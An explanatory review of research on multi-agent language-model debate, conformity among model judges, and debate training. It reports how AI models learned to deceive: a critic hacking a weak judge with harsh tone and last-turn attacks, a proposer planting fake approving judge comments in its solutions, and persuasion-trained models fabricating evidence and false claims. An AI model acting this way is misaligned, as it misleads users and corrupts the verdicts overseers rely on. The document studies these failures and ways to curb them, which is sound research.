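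*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) studied a panel of seven models from different companies. The models judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after seeing the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent, but accuracy changed by less than one point. When judges changed their verdicts, they adopted the majority verdict they had been shown 96.3 per cent of the time. Before discussion, at least one judge had dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every error was unanimous, so dissent no longer gave any warning of them.

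Shu then repeated the second look with less information to see what had caused the agreement.

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Share of the rise in unanimity it reproduced |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other judges | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasoning | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasoning | 100% |

Most of the agreement therefore appeared when the judges were asked again without influence from the others. Conformity also plays a part, because 89.5 per cent of changes followed the displayed majority even when the verdicts shown were random. Adding the real reasoning to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points.

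Shu dropped any case in which a judge's reply was unreadable, which left 291 of the original 600 pieces of code for the round-by-round figures and a separate matched set of 280 for the comparison in the table. The dropped cases were much more contested than the rest, so the panel might have behaved differently on them. Leaving out the judge responsible for most of the unreadable replies gave a similar round-by-round pattern.

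Agents that keep a right answer can still be outvoted. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed 1,754 questions from six tests for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of them, or 25.5 per cent. Majority voting was right on 74.3 per cent of all questions, and siding with the dissenter in those 175 cases would have raised that to 84.3 per cent. These figures don't count agents that started with the right answer but gave it up during the discussion.

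### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

One remedy is to start the discussion with a wider range of answers, so that the right one is more likely to be included. Giving copies of a model different roles may not widen the range. Patel (2026), in *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, compared the reasoning of three copies of Qwen2.5-14B under different role prompts and found an average similarity of 0.888, where 1 is the maximum. Some similarity is unavoidable, since all three were solving the same problem.

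Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, drew ten answers from a model and started the discussion with the five that differed most. At least one starting answer was then right on 91 per cent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 79 per cent, and on 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 74 per cent.

They also trained the agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take account of one another's confidence. In the tally model, this means a confident answer adds more than a hesitant one. Suppose three agents answer $96 with a confidence of 8 and two answer $100 with a confidence of 5. The weighted tally is 24 to 10, which gives $96 a share of 71 per cent instead of 60. The expected belief in the right answer now rises from round to round if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, but falls if the wrong agents are more confident.

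Averaged over the six tests that Zhu and colleagues used, the results were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary discussion | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Discussion from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Discussion with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Both remedies more than made up for the loss from ordinary discussion, but their gains over a simple vote are small. Varied starting answers beat the vote by about one point or less, and that method drew ten answers while the vote used five. The confidence training relied on ground truth, because it rewarded agents for being confident when they were right. Agents that started from varied answers and were trained only to pick the best one reached 74.0 and 70.0 per cent, so stated confidence seems to have added between one and two points.

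### Protecting minorities and declining to act

Another remedy is to stop agents from abandoning right answers. To estimate the most this could help, Choi and colleagues tested a rule under which agents could not change a right answer once they had given it. The rule raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71 to 83 per cent, but it requires knowing the right answer. They also tried having agents keep any answer that matched the majority, or copy the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both rules reached about 75 to 76 per cent, better than ordinary discussion but below the 76.9 per cent of a vote without discussion.

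He and colleagues tried to predict which dissenters were right. They trained a small classifier, not a language model, on 22 features of each discussion, such as how many endorsements each side received and who changed position. It overturned 48 majority votes, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the same discussions and decided which votes to overturn, it was right 70 times and wrong 94 times, and accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points.

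The classifier's gain may be slightly overstated. He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each test using the same predictions they then scored. With one cut-off for all six tests, the gain was at most 1.08 points. GPT-4o also supplied eight of the features, although the classifier still gained 1.43 points without them. Training the classifier requires disputed questions with known answers.

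A system can also leave the decision to a person when agreement looks weak. Wang and colleagues asked each model to give a probability for every option and averaged the results. They then used questions with known answers to set a cut-off that the right option would clear about 95 per cent of the time. If only one option clears the cut-off, the system acts on it, and if several do, a person decides. In physics the cut-off after the last round was 2.7 per cent. If the models gave $100 an average probability of 91 per cent and $96 the other 9 per cent, both answers would clear it, and a person would decide even if all three models had chosen $100.

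This rule flagged 81.9 per cent of the 586 unanimous mistakes, but also 31.9 per cent of the 3,434 unanimous right answers, so people would have to review more than two right answers for every mistake caught. The results varied greatly by subject: in law, the rule flagged nearly everything, right or wrong, while in mathematics it caught only 11.4 per cent of the unanimous mistakes. Simply declining to answer whenever the top option's average probability was below 95 per cent did about as well, catching 79.4 per cent of the mistakes and flagging 26.8 per cent of the right answers.

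Shu recommends running any outside check before the models see each other's verdicts, while their disagreement still shows where to look. In one experiment, Shu replaced a single judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests on the code. Before discussion, this corrected the panel's verdict in 8 of 2,037 replacements, and after a round of discussion it never changed the verdict. Even before discussion the effect was tiny, because changing one vote can only reverse a four-to-three split.

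### Training on the discussions

If the result of a discussion becomes a training label, the agents' agreement becomes the reward, as in the voting methods described earlier. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a model answered a question and revised their answers once. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to prefer the reasoning that led to the majority's final answer over any dissenters' reasoning.

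Training on labels from discussions between models raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 17.1 points on one set of mathematics problems. Similar training on votes without discussion raised it by 3.7 points. Samanta and colleagues found that, across several training methods, labels from discussions worked about as well as ground truth. Their models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and had to answer within 256 tokens, so some of the gain came from learning to finish in time. Samanta and colleagues report that improvements persisted without that limit.

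Training also made the copies agree more. With the smallest model, all three copies gave the same answer on 13.4 per cent of school mathematics problems before training and 43.4 per cent after. The chance that at least one of several attempts was right also rose, so the increased agreement wasn't simply a loss of variety. Samanta and colleagues found smaller gains with each round of training, and warned that the method could amplify a model's existing biases.

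Subramaniam and colleagues measured the accuracy and variety of models' answers over five rounds of training on mathematics problems. When they trained a single model on the answers that matched the majority, its accuracy stopped improving after the first round and then fell, and its answers became more alike. They then trained several agents separately, each on its own successful answers, with some specialising in first answers and others in revising them. This kept the answers varied, and accuracy rose from 58.8 to 66.0 per cent for Phi-3 and from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent for Mistral. This method requires developers to train and run several models instead of one.

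There is little evidence on repeated training. These five-round results cover two small models and one kind of problem. The measures of variety compare what the agents wrote, so they don't show whether the agents made the same mistakes. Neither study tracked whether unanimous wrong answers became more common from one round of training to the next.

The discussions that Wang and colleagues recorded give a rough idea of the risk. If a developer had used every unanimous answer as a label, about 15 per cent of the labels would have been wrong. Dropping the cases that their rule flagged would have cut this to about 4 per cent, but would also have removed a third of the correct labels. The remaining mistakes would be those the models were most sure of, and the developer would need fresh questions with known answers to reset the cut-off as training changed the models.

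Rewarding variety directly may not be enough to preserve it. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes three training runs in which models in a long conversation earned rewards when their messages differed in meaning from earlier messages and from one another's. The measured variety of meaning increased, but the trained models soon introduced almost no new words, while untrained models kept adding them.

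## What do models learn when they are rewarded for winning an argument?

Debate training rewards a model for persuading a judge, whereas the models in those discussions received no reward for persuading each other. Training therefore reinforces the arguments that persuade the judge, which may succeed because they are sound or because the judge has a weakness.

### When being right helps a model win

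Suppose a judge accepts a right answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. A proposer that switches from a wrong answer to a right one raises its expected reward by *t* − *f*. If the judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, *t* equals *f* and the proposer gains nothing by being right.

The critic tries to lower both probabilities. The table below starts with a hypothetical judge that accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. The last column assumes that the proposer is right on 90 of 100 questions.

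| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's gain from being right | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 87 |
| Critic exposes real mistakes | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 90 |
| Critic sways the judge by tone alone | 60% | 10% | 0.5 | 63 |
| Critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 |

In the third row, the critic's tone lowers both acceptance rates by 30 points. The verdicts become much less reliable, yet the proposer still gains 0.5 by being right. Training compares each reward with the group's average, so a critic that lowers all rewards equally doesn't change what the proposer learns.

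The critic has a strong incentive to rely on tone. If it objects only to real mistakes, it can win at most 10 of these 100 debates. To win any of the others, it has to persuade the judge to reject a right answer. As the proposer improves, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win fewer debates.

A capable judge limits this problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, without training the debaters. Debate did better only when the judge, a weaker model, exceeded a certain level of capability.

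### Better answers, worse verdicts

A 2026 experiment on competition mathematics produced something close to the third row of the table. The researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, for both debaters and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as a fixed judge. They took questions from the two hardest levels of a standard collection and ran eight debates on each of 64 questions per training step. They compared four protocols:

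1. RLVR, which the researchers expected to set the ceiling.
2. Consultancy, with no critic, which they expected to set the floor.
3. A two-turn debate, in which the critic attacks the solution before the judge decides.
4. A four-turn debate, in which the proposer replies to the critic, and the critic then speaks again.

Accuracy on questions outside the training set rose under all four protocols, and both kinds of debate finished between consultancy and RLVR. But after about 50 steps of the four-turn debate, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers, though the proposer kept improving.

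The researchers also tried the debaters' own model as the judge. At the start, it could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. With this judge, all four protocols led to similar accuracy. Even so, it came to reject more correct answers in the four-turn debate, though the change was slower and smaller.

Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to win by condemning every solution in harsh, emotive language, typically calling it incomplete or short of a full proof. In the four-turn debate, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack in its last turn. On the jacket question, such a critic might first confirm that $96 looks correct, leaving the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then call the solution wrong once the proposer can no longer reply.

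The researchers blamed two features of the game. The critic always earns more by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, with no reward for honesty, and it always has the last word. They suggested penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They had not yet tested either fix and weren't sure whether such fixes would make debate robust or just lead to subtler tricks. The penalty would also require a reliable way to check the proposer's claims, because a proposer could benefit from calling every critique spurious.

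Telling the critic to be honest doesn't solve the problem. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Kenton and colleagues told one critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic told to attack every solution. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports a similar problem in a different debate game, where trained agents exploited the weaknesses of the model assessing their claims or stopped conveying useful information.

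The mathematics results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues add that the policy could already solve most of the questions, and they think the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the policy learning to work within that limit. An honest critic also has few errors to find when the policy is usually right. Kenton and colleagues used harder questions and got better results from debate, but only after limiting the length of the critiques.

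### Why reading comprehension went better

Earlier experiments tested debate on questions about short stories that the debaters, but not the judge, could read. Each debater defended one of two assigned answers, only one of which was right, and could quote from the story.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to win debates. The debaters became more persuasive, but the judge was not clearly more accurate when it judged stronger debaters. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent over 50 training steps, but the researchers were also training it on the correct answers, which probably explains much of the gain.

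Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found a clearer benefit. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to win debates judged by a version of GPT-4 Turbo adjusted to imitate human judges. The judge, which they kept fixed, was 4 percentage points more accurate after they trained the debaters, although the debaters' reward never used ground truth. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge didn't improve the judge's accuracy.

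They also compared several ways of presenting the arguments. The figures below average over models from different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Two debaters who could reply to each other | 77% |

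Most of the advantage over a single consultant came from the judge hearing a case for both answers. The replies seem to have added little, and the judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could respond to the other.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. In the fully trained consultant's second speech, 98 per cent of the quoted material had already appeared in the first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the models with a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

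Debate training improved verdicts in the reading experiment but made them worse in the mathematics one, and the rules may explain why. In the reading task, both debaters have the same role and one defends the right answer, so a trick that works for either side gives neither a lasting advantage. In the mathematics task, only the critic benefits from a trick that makes any solution look wrong. Verified quotations also gave the judge in the reading task some ground truth. But the experiments used different models, tasks and training methods, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

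The two studies also measured success differently. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, so training could improve only how well they argued. In the mathematics study, the proposer chose its own answer, so its accuracy could rise even as the verdicts got worse.

### Persuasion without an opponent

A consultant's position resembles that of a salesperson or a campaigner. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024) as evidence that training models to satisfy human evaluators can reward convincing answers that contain factual errors.

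*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion using records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger Qwen model, playing the juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

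The 4-billion-weight prosecutor raised a sceptical juror's probability from its starting point of 10 per cent by 49 points before training and by 86 points after. It also invented more evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per trial before training to more than six after 100 steps. Training against the sceptical juror led to more trials with fabrication than training against a neutral one.

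Across 8,800 trials, Wei and colleagues found that appeals to logic and false claims were both associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, after adjusting for the case and the prompt. The reward didn't distinguish honest arguments from false ones, so training could favour whichever kind was easier to find.

Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. Models with more training were worse at recognising the same false claims, and models made more mistakes when asked mid-argument. Better fabrication detection alone did not reliably make the models more honest. The approach that best balanced persuasion and honesty combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples to imitate and a penalty for misconduct. But the penalty requires a judge that can recognise misconduct, which is much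 easier when the evidence is a fixed list.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated the customers, voters and readers, who chose between two messages, and the models trained on the messages that most of the audience preferred. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. The figures below come from the version of training in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

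| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false content, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. But it was less closely tied to success than the abstract implies. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. Their election figures come from different models. The social media figures, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement and 188.6 per cent more disinformation, do come from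 one run, but the other model produced less disinformation after training on the same task. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without winning many more customers.

The gains seem real. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, almost the same share as the simulated customers did.

### Competing with a copy of oneself

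Competition can also teach a model habits that work only against itself. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate over books, hats and balls that each player valued differently. After talking, each player privately submitted the items it wanted. If the two lists didn't add up to the available items, both scored zero.

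A player's reward is *X* + λ*Y*, where *X* is what its own items are worth to it and *Y* is what the other player's items are worth to the other player. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = 0 each player is rewarded only for its own items, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. The game's rules set the reward, so there was no judge to persuade. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself and trained on those with above-average scores.

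Over ten rounds, average scores rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with full cooperation and from 0.4 to 5.8 when each player cared only about its own items. Both versions also improved against people. False or inconsistent messages fell from 27 to 6 per cent even when the players were self-interested. Accurate messages helped the players reach a deal, and they scored nothing without one.

Under strict competition, the model reached more agreements with its copy but got no better against GPT-4. In early tests, it failed to reach agreement with people in about 95 per cent of games. It had learned to submit the items that its opponent should receive instead of its own. Suppose the model and its copy agree that the model gets three of five books and the copy gets two. The model submits two and the copy submits three, so the total is still five and the deal goes through. A person in the copy's place would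 correctly submit two, so the total would be four and the deal would fail.

Liao and colleagues think this happened because so few of the early competitive games ended in a valid agreement that training amplified an odd strategy. The result shows that a model's rising success rate against a copy of itself can be misleading, even when fixed rules determine the reward. But the model is old and was weak at the game before training, so we can't conclude that strict competition always fails.

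### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Users see only the proposer's first answer, and the critic only helps train the proposer. Kenton and colleagues therefore argue that it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. The mathematics experiment offers some support for this view, because the answers improved while the critic misled the judge.

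Kenton and colleagues' critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. They worry that limiting how much it can write, to control such tactics, also prevents it from explaining subtle mistakes. If the judge is too easily swayed, the proposer's advantage from being right can also shrink until the proposer has little to learn from.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of Arnesen's co-authors defended debate differently. Asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would encourage manipulation, he said that the opponent has to expose it and that the judge can insist on good-faith arguments. This defence depends on the opponent being able to reply, but the mathematics critic attacked in the last turn, when no reply was possible. A dishonest debater might also win with an argument too long and complicated for an honest opponent to refute.

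The argument that only the proposer matters is weaker when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where each role supplied about half of every training batch. The model could learn to be dishonest only when given the critic's prompt, or the dishonesty could spread to its ordinary answers. Even the first outcome would be a problem if a user asked the model to review some work, because that task is much like the critic's.

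Kenton and colleagues worry that a model rewarded for cheating on coding tests might come to believe more generally that the ends justify the means, and they hope that debate will catch such cheating before training rewards it. But if bad habits can spread this way, rewarding the critic for successful lies could cause the same harm. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on persuasion and deception to future work.

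The closest evidence comes from Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models. After training only on trials, the models also invented more claims when trying to persuade someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice. The 8-billion-weight model's fabrications more than doubled in these settings. Both tasks still involved persuasion, so the result shows that dishonest habits can spread between kinds of persuasion, but it doesn't show that they affect answers to ordinary questions. Wei and colleagues also cite Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that deception learned in training sometimes spread to unrelated tasks.

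A direct test would compare a model trained in both roles with one trained only as the proposer. Researchers could ask both models ordinary questions, have them review correct work, and count their false claims and unfounded objections.

Developers could avoid the problem by using separate models for the two roles, though Kenton and colleagues point out that this would double the memory needed for the weights. Another option is to leave the critic untrained. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this using best-of-N selection instead of training, on 28 questions involving code, abstract puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic generally made the selected answers more accurate. Choosing the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain, but the test was too small to rule out a modest one. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, by contrast, debate with a frozen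 critic did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse.

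## Can debate training reduce reward hacking?

Debate training may be worthwhile even if the critic misleads the judge, provided that the proposer gives better answers than one trained to persuade the same judge without a critic. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two in runs long enough for accuracy to peak and then decline without a critic. Debate raised the proposer's best accuracy only slightly, but it prevented the decline.

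### How the experiment worked

The policy played both proposer and critic, and was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fixed judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems came from a private collection resembling the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The team trained the policy on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

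When the judge tried to solve the problems itself, it got about two-thirds right. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the votes determined the proposer's reward, *r*, and the critic's, 1 − *r*. The team used the answer key only to measure the results and to supply the reward in one RLVR comparison run, which gives a rough ceiling for the other methods. They also did three runs without a critic and four with one.

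To see whether the policy was exploiting the judge, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and it falls whether the judge starts accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. A judge that accepts 54 of 60 right answers and 16 of 40 wrong ones, like Judge A in the first section, scores

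MCC = (54 × 24 − 16 × 6) / √(70 × 60 × 40 × 30) ≈ 0.53.

The numerator multiplies the two kinds of correct verdict (54 acceptances and 24 rejections) and subtracts the product of the two kinds of mistake. The denominator scales the result by the numbers of accepted, rejected, right and wrong answers. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that always pass, the judge accepts all 40 of them and its MCC drops to −0.21.

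### A small gain in accuracy that lasted

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. Accuracy on unseen problems rose and then declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training.

| Training | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
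| Judge's verdict, with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
| Ground truth (RLVR) | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on ground truth:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

In absolute terms, this is a gain of about two percentage points. The team estimated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this overstates the certainty because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The comparison may also slightly favour debate, because a run that stays near its peak for a long time has more chances of a high score by luck.

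Lasting accuracy matters more than peak accuracy. The team located both peaks with the answer key, which developers wouldn't have on the tasks where they most need a model as the judge. Those developers would see only the reward. Without a critic, the reward keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall, so they could stop training near 72.6 per cent only by luck. With a critic, stopping late would reduce accuracy only slightly.

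The proposer learned more slowly in the debate runs, which could by itself delay reward hacking. To keep debate training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would have helped to separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning. But slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because the debate runs reached a higher accuracy than the others ever did, and their late solutions lacked the worst of the tricks that appeared without a critic.

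### What the policy learned with and without a critic

In the strangest of those tricks, the proposer trained without a critic began to fill its solutions with comments written as if by the judge or an approving critic. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60 per cent mark. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproved shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, sometimes just repeating the proposer's steps.

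Kenton and colleagues give an example in which a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, in order, during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. The proposer reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ or 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, and the right answer is 704. The solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", which uses the critic's name from the prompts, although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning and accepted 128.

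With a critic, the proposer late in training still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it no longer showed the other behaviours. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which the judge often found convincing, and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The answer relied on a boundary value that can't be reached under the problem's conditions. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem mishandled a special case, and the judge worked through the solution and dismissed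 the objection. These are selected examples, and the team says it doesn't fully understand which tricks debate prevents or why.

The experiment also suggests why tricks that fool the judge spread so easily from one problem to another. When the team trained without a critic on a fifth of the problems, the policy's reward from the judge still transferred fairly well to unseen problems. But in RLVR, training on the smaller set produced a wide gap between reward on training problems and on unseen ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge is much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could lead the policy to fool it on many others.

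### Limiting the critic's words

All these results depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques became much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues describe in a separate account of the work how the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The proposer had little to learn from because it lost almost every time.

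In the main runs, the team told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

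Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably produce a critic that hacks the judge unless developers restrict the players. They trace part of the problem to the order of play. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution it sees, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Some of the critic's advantage is intentional, since it forces the proposer to write very convincing solutions.

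The cost of the limit is that the judge may reward a subtly wrong answer that a longer critique would have exposed.

A developer without an answer key could at least detect the worst failure, because the critic's win rate would approach 100 per cent. The developer would have more trouble noticing a critic that wins 40 per cent of debates when only 20 per cent of the answers are wrong. Finding a limit that balances the game therefore seems to require some problems with known answers, even if the training doesn't use them.

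Several other ways of helping the judge did worse than the word limit:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The team had the judge choose the better of two solutions instead of assessing one. The policy hacked this reward faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** They asked the proposer to write short, numbered steps that would be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in ordinary training without a critic, perhaps because the format distracted the policy from the mathematics.
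- **Draws.** In preliminary runs, allowing a debate to end in a draw produced results similar to or worse than those without a critic.

### Which judges can use a critique?

A sound critique helps only if the judge can use it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared judges with and without a critic on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. They did no training. In each of five pairings, a stronger model acted as both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged.

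Each judge was scored by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting nearly everything. Samples of correct verdicts were also reviewed to see how often the judge had checked the work itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the work, no critic | Judge checked the work, with a critic |
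|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge or slightly worse, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Because these two factors were either both present or both absent, the experiment can't show whether one matters more. With only five pairings, it also can't fully separate their effects from those of the models' general capability.

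The size of the benefit also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. Accepting wrong answers is the mistake that matters most in training. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit.

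Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, so unlike the DeepMind critic, it acted more like an additional grader than an opponent, and it erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers. A developer could use the two conditions to rule out unsuitable pairings before training, but passing doesn't guarantee that the critic will remain useful once it starts learning to win.

The rules of the DeepMind game also made judging harder than it might be elsewhere. The judge had to rule on the final answer alone, because a flawed argument can still reach the right number, so after finding a flaw it might still have to solve the problem itself. A judge that graded the reasoning could stop at the first serious mistake. But Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasion from sound reasoning on tasks with no definite answer.

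### Does the critic need training?

A fixed critic can't learn to bluff. One worked well in the best-of-N test by Arcadia Alignment, but not in DeepMind's preliminary training runs.

For each question in the best-of-N test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each critique and estimated the probability that the solution was right. The researchers could strengthen the critic by picking the critiques that lowered this probability most, and the proposer by picking the solutions whose scores held up best under criticism. This let them vary the pressure on each side separately, which is difficult in a training run.

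The jacket question shows why a fixed critic might be enough. The figures here are hypothetical probabilities that the judge gives to two solutions.

| Solution | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average with a critique | After the strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $96 (right) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| $100 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

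Without a critique, the judge prefers the wrong answer. Only one of the three critiques of that answer identifies the mistake, but it lowers the answer's average enough for $96 to win. $96 also wins, by a wider margin, when the strongest critique is chosen.

The real results followed a similar pattern. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the drop in accuracy, and selecting the strongest critiques barely changed average accuracy further. A follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging over them.

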